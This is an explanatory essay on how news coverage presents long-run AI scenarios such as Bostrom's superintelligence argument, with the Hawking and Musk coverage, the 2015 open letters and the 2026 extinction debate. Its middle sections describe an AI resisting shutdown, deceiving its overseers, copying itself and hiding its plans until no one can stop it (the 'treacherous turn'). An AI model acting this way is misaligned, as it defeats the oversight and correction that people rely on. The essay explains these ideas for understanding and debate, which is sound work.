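# How media coverage shapes public understanding of long-run AI scenarios

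## What long-run AI scenarios are and how they reach the public

Long-run AI scenarios are accounts of where artificial intelligence (AI) could take humanity over years or decades. Some end in human extinction or in machines that nobody can control, some in a small group ruling everyone else, and some in lasting abundance. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out most of these accounts in books and papers, largely for one another. Most other people learn about them from news stories, talks, videos or posts, or from someone who has seen one. Public understanding of the scenarios therefore depends partly on how faithfully these sources convey the original arguments.

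### The main scenarios

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most of the other scenarios start from the assumption that it exists. In the usual account, it arises through self-improvement. Once AI systems do AI research better than people, each generation helps build a more capable one, and progress may become too fast for anyone to follow or check. Researchers disagree about how fast and how far this would go.

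In the loss-of-control scenario, people build such a system and cannot make it pursue what they want. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system pursuing it keeps running, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist shutdown. It might deceive its overseers or copy itself to other computers. In the extreme case, humanity goes extinct. The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects a step in the argument because he thinks a machine can be extremely intelligent and have no drive to preserve itself.

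In scenarios of concentrated power, the AI obeys its owners, and the danger comes from what they use it to do. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government or company with a long enough lead in AI might do without them and keep power indefinitely. In a related scenario, smaller groups might use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid.

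Abundance is the hopeful scenario, in which AI does most of the work, goods become cheap, medical research speeds up, and people live longer and richer lives. Many who expect this also take extinction seriously, because superintelligence could produce either outcome, depending on whether people keep control of it. Sorting experts into optimists and pessimists can miss this overlap.

### Existential risk and p(doom)

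An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people, but it doesn't count because Europe recovered. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived it, so an editor who changes "existential" to "extinction" in a headline narrows the claim.

People in the field often state the risk as a p(doom), their own probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on the online forum LessWrong around 2009 and reached newspapers in 2023. The number looks precise but doesn't specify which outcomes count as doom, over what period, or whether the speaker is assuming that someone builds superintelligence.

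The probability in a news story about AI risk depends heavily on which outcome the reporter chooses. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction at about 20%. Within a week the *Independent* ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Reporters can also truthfully cite either the mean or the median of a survey. When AI researchers estimated in 2023 the chance of extinction, or of similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within a hundred years, their mean answer was 14.4% and their median 5%.

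Even when the media quote a figure accurately, it may mean something different to the public than it does to researchers. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is a journalist's observation, not a measurement. Even if it is right, the public has not necessarily misunderstood, because a sincere 10% estimate of extinction is alarming even when the person giving it is unsure of the figure.

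### The chain of transmission

A scenario typically starts in a book or paper and reaches the public in stages, with someone deciding at each stage what to keep. Someone first condenses it into an open letter, press release or post. Journalists and presenters then turn that into a news story, talk or video, and the audience repeats what it remembers in conversation.

Scholars have reason to keep conditions, definitions and replies to objections, because other scholars will attack whatever they leave out. Trade publishers favour a bold title and a single thesis, but even a bold title can include a condition, as in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

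Advocates, press officers and researchers writing independently form the next link in the chain. People who draft open letters want signatures, so they keep the conclusion that all the signatories share and drop the reasoning, on which signatories differ. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk was a single sentence that didn't explain how extinction would happen. A company's press office has a product to sell, which may give it a reason to stress the technology's power or play down its dangers. Posts don't need an editor's approval, and they can start the chain without drawing on a book. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views and, as Axios reported, added to alarm that was already reaching the US Senate.

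Reporters and editors have limited time and space. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw's study of the 1968 US presidential campaign, noted that a newspaper used only about 15% of the material available to it on a given day, and that television had even less room. Websites have since removed the limit on pages, but readers' patience is still limited. Reporters and editors usually keep what is new, who said it, who disagrees, and a number if there is one. A two-hour podcast has room for the whole argument, though the clip people share from it may last a minute.

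Conversation is the last step, and nobody edits it. A friend passes on the gist, perhaps with a famous name or the percentage. McCombs and Shaw observed that most of what people know about politics comes second or third hand, from the media or from other people. This must be even more true of superintelligence, because voters can't check a forecast about machines that don't exist yet the way they can check a politician's claim about prices by going to the supermarket.

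A claim is distorted when the version that reaches an audience differs from the original in content or certainty. Shortening a claim does not by itself distort it. For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving gives a 50% chance of doom on the assumption that someone creates superintelligence. A journalist can report this estimate fairly without giving Irving's reasons, but leaving out the assumption would turn it into an estimate of the overall chance of doom.

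Uptake is what an audience understands, believes and remembers after exposure to coverage. It can be poor even when the coverage is undistorted, because people fit what they read to ideas they already hold. For example, a reader who associates dangerous AI with film robots may remember a careful article on misaligned goals as being about robots.

### Framing, agenda-setting and salience

Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, which influences how an audience thinks about it. According to Entman's *Framing* (1993), a full frame defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy, though many texts do only some of this. Entman illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would probably kill 600 and offered a choice of two programmes. One would save 200 people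 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was favoured by 72%. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people dying, support for it fell to 22%.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared how US outlets of different political leanings reported the failures and limits of AI systems. In its examples, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose crude guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about losing control over human civilization. The first frame presents readers with a faulty product that better engineering might fix, and the second with a threat to the species, for which the obvious remedy is to stop building it. The paper did not count these passages,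 so they show that both frames are in use but not how common either is.

Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which subjects people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In a first test of this idea, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues most concerned them, regardless of what politicians were saying, and coded the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis on each issue in major news items correlated almost perfectly (0.967) with the voters' emphasis. They noted that this did not prove influence. Editors may be responding to their readers' concerns, or both may be responding to events.

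For AI, Allaham and colleagues measured the media side of such a comparison. In their sample of English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, 44.6% of South African articles covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, a category that includes inequality, compared with 25.1% of Israeli articles. If agenda-setting works for AI as it seemed to work in Chapel Hill, South Africans should be more likely than Israelis to name inequality when asked what worries them about AI. The study did not survey the public in either country, so it did not test this prediction.

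Salience has two meanings in this literature. Entman used it for how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a text makes a piece of information. For public opinion, the more useful meaning is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues, as distinct from what the person believes about it. Two American polls from September 2026 show how much importance and belief can differ. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, only 1% named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's top problem, while 30% named the government and 13% the cost of living.

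These results are compatible, since a person can fear AI but worry more about the rent. The gap also partly reflects how the polls were conducted. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked about AI directly, whereas Gallup asks people to name a problem unprompted. Gallup also dates its poll 1 September, before most of that month's coverage of extinction.

### Accuracy, belief and priority

Arguments about the media and AI often conflate three questions: whether coverage is accurate, whether it changes what people believe, and whether it changes which problems they consider most important. Each question needs different evidence. To judge accuracy, researchers compare a story with the original argument. They can then use content analysis, the systematic coding of a sample of texts, to measure how widespread a pattern is. The best tool for testing effects on belief is a survey experiment, in which researchers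 randomly assign people to see different material so that they can attribute differences in the answers to it. To measure changes in priorities, researchers can ask people to rank AI against other problems, preferably more than once.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. A misleading headline may mislead nobody, because readers discount it or read no further. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" its influence on an audience. Accurate coverage can push a subject up the public agenda if it is frequent. A poll can find widespread alarm without identifying its source, which might be a news story, a film or a bad experience with a chatbot at work.

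There is a lot of research on public attitudes to AI, but it is of little help in understanding long-run scenarios. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies published since 2011. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news media. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, was almost absent from the empirical work. Biały and colleagues also found that researchers used "perception", "attitude" and "opinion" interchangeably. Someone may perceive AI as powerful, dislike it and have no opinion about extinction, and a survey that blurs the terms will miss these differences. Their search ended in March 2025, so the review excludes any research prompted by the events of 2026, but the gaps it found explain why so much of the argument about media effects has relied on studies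 of other subjects.

### Three views of what coverage does

Some scholars hold that coverage misstates the arguments by omitting their conditions and uncertainty, so that the public debates something no serious author proposed. Others object more to the subject than to the inaccuracy, saying that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes or soon will, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. A third group sees the same coverage as a warning people need, and accepts some loss of nuance so that people will hear it.

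This dispute is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. Those who complain of misstatement and those who welcome the warning disagree about how much of the original argument reaches the public intact, and whether an ordinary reader ends up with roughly the right idea. The complaint that coverage distracts from present harms holds only if people who worry more about extinction then worry less about bias or jobs, or press less hard for remedies. Both defenders of the warning and critics who blame coverage for harm assume that it changes people's beliefs and priorities. People also disagree about how likely the scenarios are, which no study of the media can resolve.

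## The view that coverage misstates the arguments

In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and brought the dangers of advanced AI into the news. Bostrom argued that a machine could destroy humanity without malice, consciousness or a body, by being very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Critics of the coverage say that the press replaced this argument with a picture of evil robots.

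Critics of the coverage think the image of an evil robot misleads both doubters and believers. A doubter can dismiss the robot because machines have no feelings, or because the robots of 2015 could barely open a door, and may think this refutes Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on machines having feelings or physical skill. A believer will watch for a machine that becomes conscious or carries a gun, and may see nothing to fear in software that does neither.

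### Bostrom's argument

The argument starts from the claim that intelligence does not determine goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and such skill can serve almost any end. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. People find this hard to imagine because every mind they know well is human, and evolution gave humans similar wants. The thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

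Next, Bostrom argued that machines with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. He called this instrumental convergence. These intermediate goals include staying switched on, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. The sand-counter would resist shutdown even without any fear of death, because it couldn't count sand while switched off. Bostrom disliked calling these tendencies "drives" because nobody feels a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps people with most of their other aims.

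The argument also requires the AI to have a lead in capability, because none of this would matter if the machine were weak. Bostrom thought that an AI able to improve itself might become so much more capable than people and rival systems that it could get its way worldwide. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* compares humanity's bargaining position with that of chimpanzees facing humans.

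The remaining step is that values are hard to specify. In a passage from the book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, programmers give an AI the goal of making their project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it does this by answering questions helpfully and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it finds that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. This is what the programmers asked for, so the AI has not rebelled or malfunctioned. If it can foresee their objections, it may also hide the plan until nobody can stop it. This possibility, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn, makes good behaviour in testing weak evidence of safety.

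Together, the steps imply that if a superintelligence's goal left out human welfare, it would probably take resources that people need to live, and people could not prevent it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction, keeps two qualifications that headlines tended to drop: catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, and the explosion is itself only "a serious possibility". "Default" here means what happens if nobody solves the problem first. Bostrom also thought there was a significant chance of extremely good outcomes.

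The famous paperclip example, which goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the argument. In the version Chen (2014) gave newspaper readers in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a machine aims to get as many paperclips as possible. It collects them, works out that it would get more if it were smarter, and improves itself. It then buys paperclips, steals them and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory for them.

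According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the idea, making paperclips suits Bostrom's example because the goal is so unlikely and carries so little emotional weight. If he had used a machine built to win wars, readers would have blamed the war. With no villain or sinister purpose in the story, the disaster has to come from great capability combined with a goal that takes no account of people. The example assumes the machine's lead in capability without showing that any machine will gain one, and this is the step that informed sceptics most often reject.

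### Hawking, Musk and the robots

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported that he expected it to redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, until slowly evolving humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". This clearly describes how AI could become more capable than humans, but the remarks the BBC quoted didn't mention the AI's goals, so readers had to guess why a more capable machine would be deadly. The BBC also put the subheading "Rise of the robots" over several paragraphs that didn't mention robots.

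Other outlets filled the gap differently. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking: Artificial intelligence could end the human race* opened with a "robot revolution". In *Stephen Hawking warns 'artificial intelligence could spell the end'*, Sutherland (2014) told Weather Network readers that advanced AI meant computers that are "truly self-aware". In *Stephen Hawking: artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published in the magazine *Dazed*, Tsjeng (2014) joked that Siri might one day harvest people's grandchildren as fuel cells, and invited "puny meat sacks" to embrace their true masters.

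These additions match almost exactly the three misconceptions about consciousness, evil and robots in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, used a headline about Hawking and the "rise of robots" as its example and addressed each misconception in turn.

- **Consciousness** makes no difference to the danger. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing.
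- **Evil** is unnecessary too. People who flood an anthill to build a dam have nothing against ants, and a heat-seeking missile needs no hatred to have a target.
- **Robots** are optional, because a superintelligence with an internet connection could make money and pay people to act for it.

The institute thought such articles spread because "fear sells", which is plausible, but it offered no data on clicks or sales. Some writers were also not trying to explain Bostrom. Tsjeng was plainly joking, and most of these stories were about Hawking, who had left out the goals himself.

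Musk is a harder case for the critics, because he supplied the lurid images. In June 2014 he brought up *The Terminator* in an interview with the channel CNBC, as Hern and Gibbs (2014) reported in the *Guardian*. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported it under a headline that was perfectly accurate. He also said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*

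Even so, the headline left out part of Musk's remark. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quoted him at greater length. Musk went on to describe the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and added that it "doesn't work out". The man's misplaced confidence is close to Bostrom's point about specifying values, but people who read only the headline saw just the demon, which is evil by definition.

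A similar gap between headline and text appears in articles about Bostrom himself. Matthews (2014), in *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, summarised the argument for Vox fairly, including the hope that superintelligent machines might cure diseases and free people from work, but the headline replaced "might, unless" with "will". Reason's *How To Thwart A Robot Apocalypse* discussed badly set goals and loss of control, and mentioned robots only in its title. The online magazine *Slate* ran an extract from Bostrom's own book as "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to that extract and recommended the book as support for "your fears of Skynet", the computer network in the *Terminator* films.

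These articles show that a reader in 2014 could find the argument in the ordinary press. Chen explained it correctly in a few hundred words, and so did a magazine piece that Innovation Toronto reposted as *Frankenstein's paperclips*. The piece concluded that AIs need not have human-like motives. The complaint is therefore stronger against headlines and pictures than against journalism as a whole. Critics also chose their examples because they were bad, so the examples cannot show how common the fault was.

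### The open letters of 2015

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter is a cleaner test of the coverage than Hawking's interview, because anyone can compare the coverage with a short written text. The signatories recommended more research on making AI do what people want. They thought an end to disease and poverty was conceivable, and their most negative phrase was "potential pitfalls". The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it was mild enough for LeCun to sign alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

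The technology site CNET covered the open letter under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Statt (2015) began the story with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". "Sociopathic" implies that the machine has a personality disorder, and "enslave" implies that it has a use for people, whereas in Bostrom's scenario people are an obstacle. Statt did say that such a machine was decades away, and quoted the letter's key sentence about AI doing what people want.

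In *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity*, published on the Irish site Silicon Republic, Gorey (2015) also quoted the letter fairly, but under a picture of a Terminator. Gorey wrote that the group wanted more regulation, which the letter does not request. IFLScience, a popular science site, captioned a picture with the claim that leading thinkers were acting "to prevent the creation of terminators". *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) had a sober headline but still carried a photograph of a humanoid robot.

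*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by the journalist Erik Sofge in Popular Science, was the angriest response. Sofge accused reporters of lying to their readers and pointed out that neither CNET nor BBC News had quoted anyone who helped write the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to it, told him it was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaching an applicant's privacy. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that the press had fixed on superintelligence.

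Musk then announced a gift of $10 million for AI safety research, which the institute would administer, and spoke of scenarios in which civilization does not recover. Sofge added an update to his story conceding that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. The research document attached to the letter had included a section on the subject. The reporters had exaggerated the letter, but they were more accurate about some of the people behind it than Sofge first allowed. The institute does not seem to have objected to the coverage, since its announcement lists both CNET and the BBC as samples.

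Later that year a different letter made the confusion worse. More than 1,000 researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, for which "killer robots" was a reasonable nickname. These weapons are dangerous because people build them to kill, which requires neither superintelligence nor a mistake about goals. But Hawking, Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had signed both letters, and journalists linked the topics. The third paragraph of The Conversation's *Open letter* moves from the weapons to some signatories' warnings about AI in general, and then to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's view that robots might take over and keep people as pets. A reader could easily conclude that armed drones were what made Hawking fear for the human race.

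### Errors by the debunkers

People who tried to calm the public also misstated the argument. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed Bostrom's book and complained about op-ed writers who claimed to refute Musk and Bill Gates by listing what AI could not yet do. They missed the book's central claim that highly intelligent machines may be decades away, but making them safe may be hard enough to justify starting now.

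Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI safety, had described the same error in December 2014. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin because the work might take decades, as with climate change. The other mistake was to think that an AI would "wake up" and want to wipe people out. The worry was that it would cause human extinction as a side effect of using all available resources. The Forum illustrated the article with a humanoid robot's hand.

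In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that both sides had "appeared in caricature", with headlines that offered either doom or a reprieve from it. Khatchadourian had space that few news stories have, and used it to explain the argument, including intermediate goals and the control problem, and to quote Bostrom's admission that many points in his book were probably wrong.

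Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, argued in the 2018 paper *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* that such errors are hard to undo, because people go on being influenced by a false claim after they have accepted the correction. He therefore thought it better to stop the error from spreading, and proposed teaching prominent voices the facts, damaging the reputations of those who spread misinformation, and mobilising against companies that profit from telling the public their technology is safe. He also suggested legal requirements, citing the US government's case against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Where prevention fails, he favoured warning people in advance and explaining in detail why the false claim is wrong.

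Baum took his evidence from research on other subjects, such as global warming, where scientists can check claims against measurements. Because superintelligence does not exist, only some claims about it can be checked. An editor can read Bostrom's work to confirm that he never predicted hateful robots, but no similar check can settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Penalties for "misinformation" on that question could punish one side of an honest disagreement.

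### Misstating the argument or misstating AI

Scholars who agree that the coverage is misleading do not always mean the same thing. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) held online interviews in the summer of 2020 with 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and the social sciences, and asked which stories about AI were most common. In science fiction, the interviewees named *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. They all disliked how stories alternated between presenting AI as a menace and as a miracle cure, and Chubb and colleagues concluded that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public.

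Almost all the interviewees also thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction. In their view, even an accurate summary of Bostrom would have given readers a false idea of AI. The Future of Life Institute wanted the press to leave out robots but keep covering superintelligence, whereas most of these academics would have left out both.

The interviews are weak evidence about the public. Chubb and colleagues state that they recorded which stories experts believed were common, and did not examine the stories themselves. Their questions also assumed that some stories dominate. The interviews took place two years before ChatGPT, and one scientist's remark that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can do describes the AI of 2020 and is now outdated.

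### The case for the Terminator

Some people who worry about AI think the film comparison is largely right. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk, the pseudonymous writer skluug argued that the case for concern rests on two claims, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. In skluug's view, anyone who has seen *The Terminator* already understands both.

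Skynet does not hate anyone in the Terminator films, as skluug showed from the scripts. Critics who object to comparing AI risk with the films usually say that the machines in them hate humanity. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that AI risk did not look much like a story of robots with "a deep loathing for humanity", and Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a Terminator on every article. In the first film, however, Skynet attacks because it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. HAL turns on his crew because they discuss disconnecting him, which he thinks would endanger the mission. Both plots are about instrumental convergence and illustrate it rather well.

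In the essay, skluug also argues that a later Vox article by Dylan Matthews, on why an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*, got both the film and the research wrong. When Christiano wrote about machines seeking "influence", Matthews took him to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he meant control of resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, which brings his scenario much closer to the film.

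There is also a practical argument for comparing AI risk to films. The philosopher Toby Ord has credited the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for tracking real asteroids. And someone who insists that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, then describes machines killing everyone, is likely to confuse an audience.

The comparison still brings in some of the errors on the institute's list. In the second film, Skynet becomes "self aware" at 2:14 in the morning, shortly before it turns on people, which makes consciousness look like the trigger. The war is also a fairly even fight, so the film leaves out most of the AI's lead in capability. skluug accepts that last point and answers that the real danger would then be "worse than Terminator". Perhaps more importantly, a still of a metal skeleton with red eyes doesn't explain Skynet's reasons.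 Neither side of this dispute has tested whether the image reminds readers of those reasons or just of a monster.

### Whether an accurate version would convince

Some well-informed people were not persuaded by the real argument, although critics of the coverage sometimes write as if hearing it would make the public take the risk seriously. Even Brundage, who admired the book, thought it "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid takeover, and set out three objections.

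The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it, so one project could not get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, doubted that an AI improving itself would cause a sudden jump, because she found surprisingly little evidence that more effort reliably speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, suspected that machines might be limited by the same complexity that limits human brains. All three were disputing the idea of a capability lead, so a reader could agree with any of them and still accept everything Bostrom wrote about goals.

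Other sceptics objected to the timing. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". That objection looks weaker now, while Hanson's has held up better because it depends on how evenly progress is spread among competitors, not on when machines reach a given level. Bengio changed his mind after systems such as ChatGPT appeared, and is now among the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe.

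Bad coverage could therefore either raise or lower readers' concern about AI. The evil robot may have led some readers to laugh at an argument that would have worried them, and it may equally have frightened others who would have sided with Hanson if they had seen the full argument.

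## The view that extinction coverage hides present harms

Another group of critics argues that even a perfectly accurate newspaper story about Bostrom's argument could do harm if it replaced one about AI's effects today. Most of these critics think extinction by AI is too unlikely or too speculative for the front page. They would rather read about false arrests, deepfake pornography or lost jobs.

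The journal *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial, a few weeks after the heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The headline was "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which Price and Connelly (2023) quoted in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarised the editors' two main reasons. The first is that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

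Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender listed the neglected harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. AI already contributes to discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Management software deprives workers of wages they are owed, and contractors who label toxic material for AI companies often find the work traumatic. Hanna and Bender criticized company labs for publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

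Critics made this complaint again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post and an estimate by another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, wrote that the coverage misdirected attention from something deadlier, the collapse of the US agencies that should protect the public. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, included data centres and the use of AI in war among the neglected subjects.

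These critics make claims about motive (companies gain from the fear), evidence (the press reports speculation as fact) and attention (extinction draws attention away from present harms). Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a company might exploit a real danger, and sincere scientists might distract the public without meaning to.

### Why a company might want people to fear its product

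Companies don't usually advertise their products as lethal, but critics argue that fear of extinction flatters AI companies, since only a very powerful machine could kill everyone. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, adds that this fear helps companies win laws that protect them from competitors and helps distance executives from their bad decisions. In Bode's view, the press also benefits, because doomsday stories attract clicks without challenging anyone rich or powerful.

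Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes how one such story spread. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 included a frightening account of the model's behaviour but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The writer Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the account in much the same form. No law required OpenAI to publish the document, so the article suggests the company may have seen a scary story as good advertising.

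In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives instead point to future dangers, which makes present harms look small and their companies look like the only ones able to control what they have built.

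Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from events in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and then praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. These events fit the theory, but they don't show that talk of extinction changed her mind. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story's power than that they agreed on a plan.

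Swoboda and colleagues doubt the motive claim. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes from one side of the dispute, but readers can check its reasoning. They point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the risks of their products, and that companies invite regulation when they frighten the public. They also found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both this growth and the concern about extinction.

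In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), the computer scientist Newport calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". He argues that companies that believe their products could destroy humanity should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't believe it are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. A company can reply that less careful rivals would carry on without it. Newport thinks this reply is absurd, and imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist.

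Many people in the industry seem to mean what they say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Anthropic employees who spend their days watching AI improve and their evenings discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. It added that almost any message from such a company sounds suspicious, because people ask why it is racing to build something so dangerous. By September, Newport had come to think that belief in a coming superintelligence, more than money, drove much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour, as he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

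In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology journalism, traces warnings of extinction from AI to two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong and writers such as Yudkowsky, try to improve their reasoning. Effective altruists look for the ways of giving that do the most good, and many decided that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a lot of money to reduce it. Weiss-Blatt credits three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the growth of hundreds of organisations concerned with the risk. She adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

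Weiss-Blatt complains that news stories rarely mention any of this. She asks reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She also wants them to cover outcomes between utopia and apocalypse, stop describing AI as if it had human feelings, and quote balanced sources with evidence instead of the loudest pundits.

Her account doesn't fit well with the idea that talk of extinction is marketing, because the campaigners she describes want to pause or stop the companies' work. The campaigners and the companies do share ideas. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has boasted that the site heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, some executives probably held these beliefs before they had a product to sell.

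Reporters who follow Weiss-Blatt's advice should apply it to the critics as well. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI, said that present problems deserved full attention and that much of the talk about AI's future was speculative. A speaker's interests are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't show whether it is true.

### Speculation reported as fact

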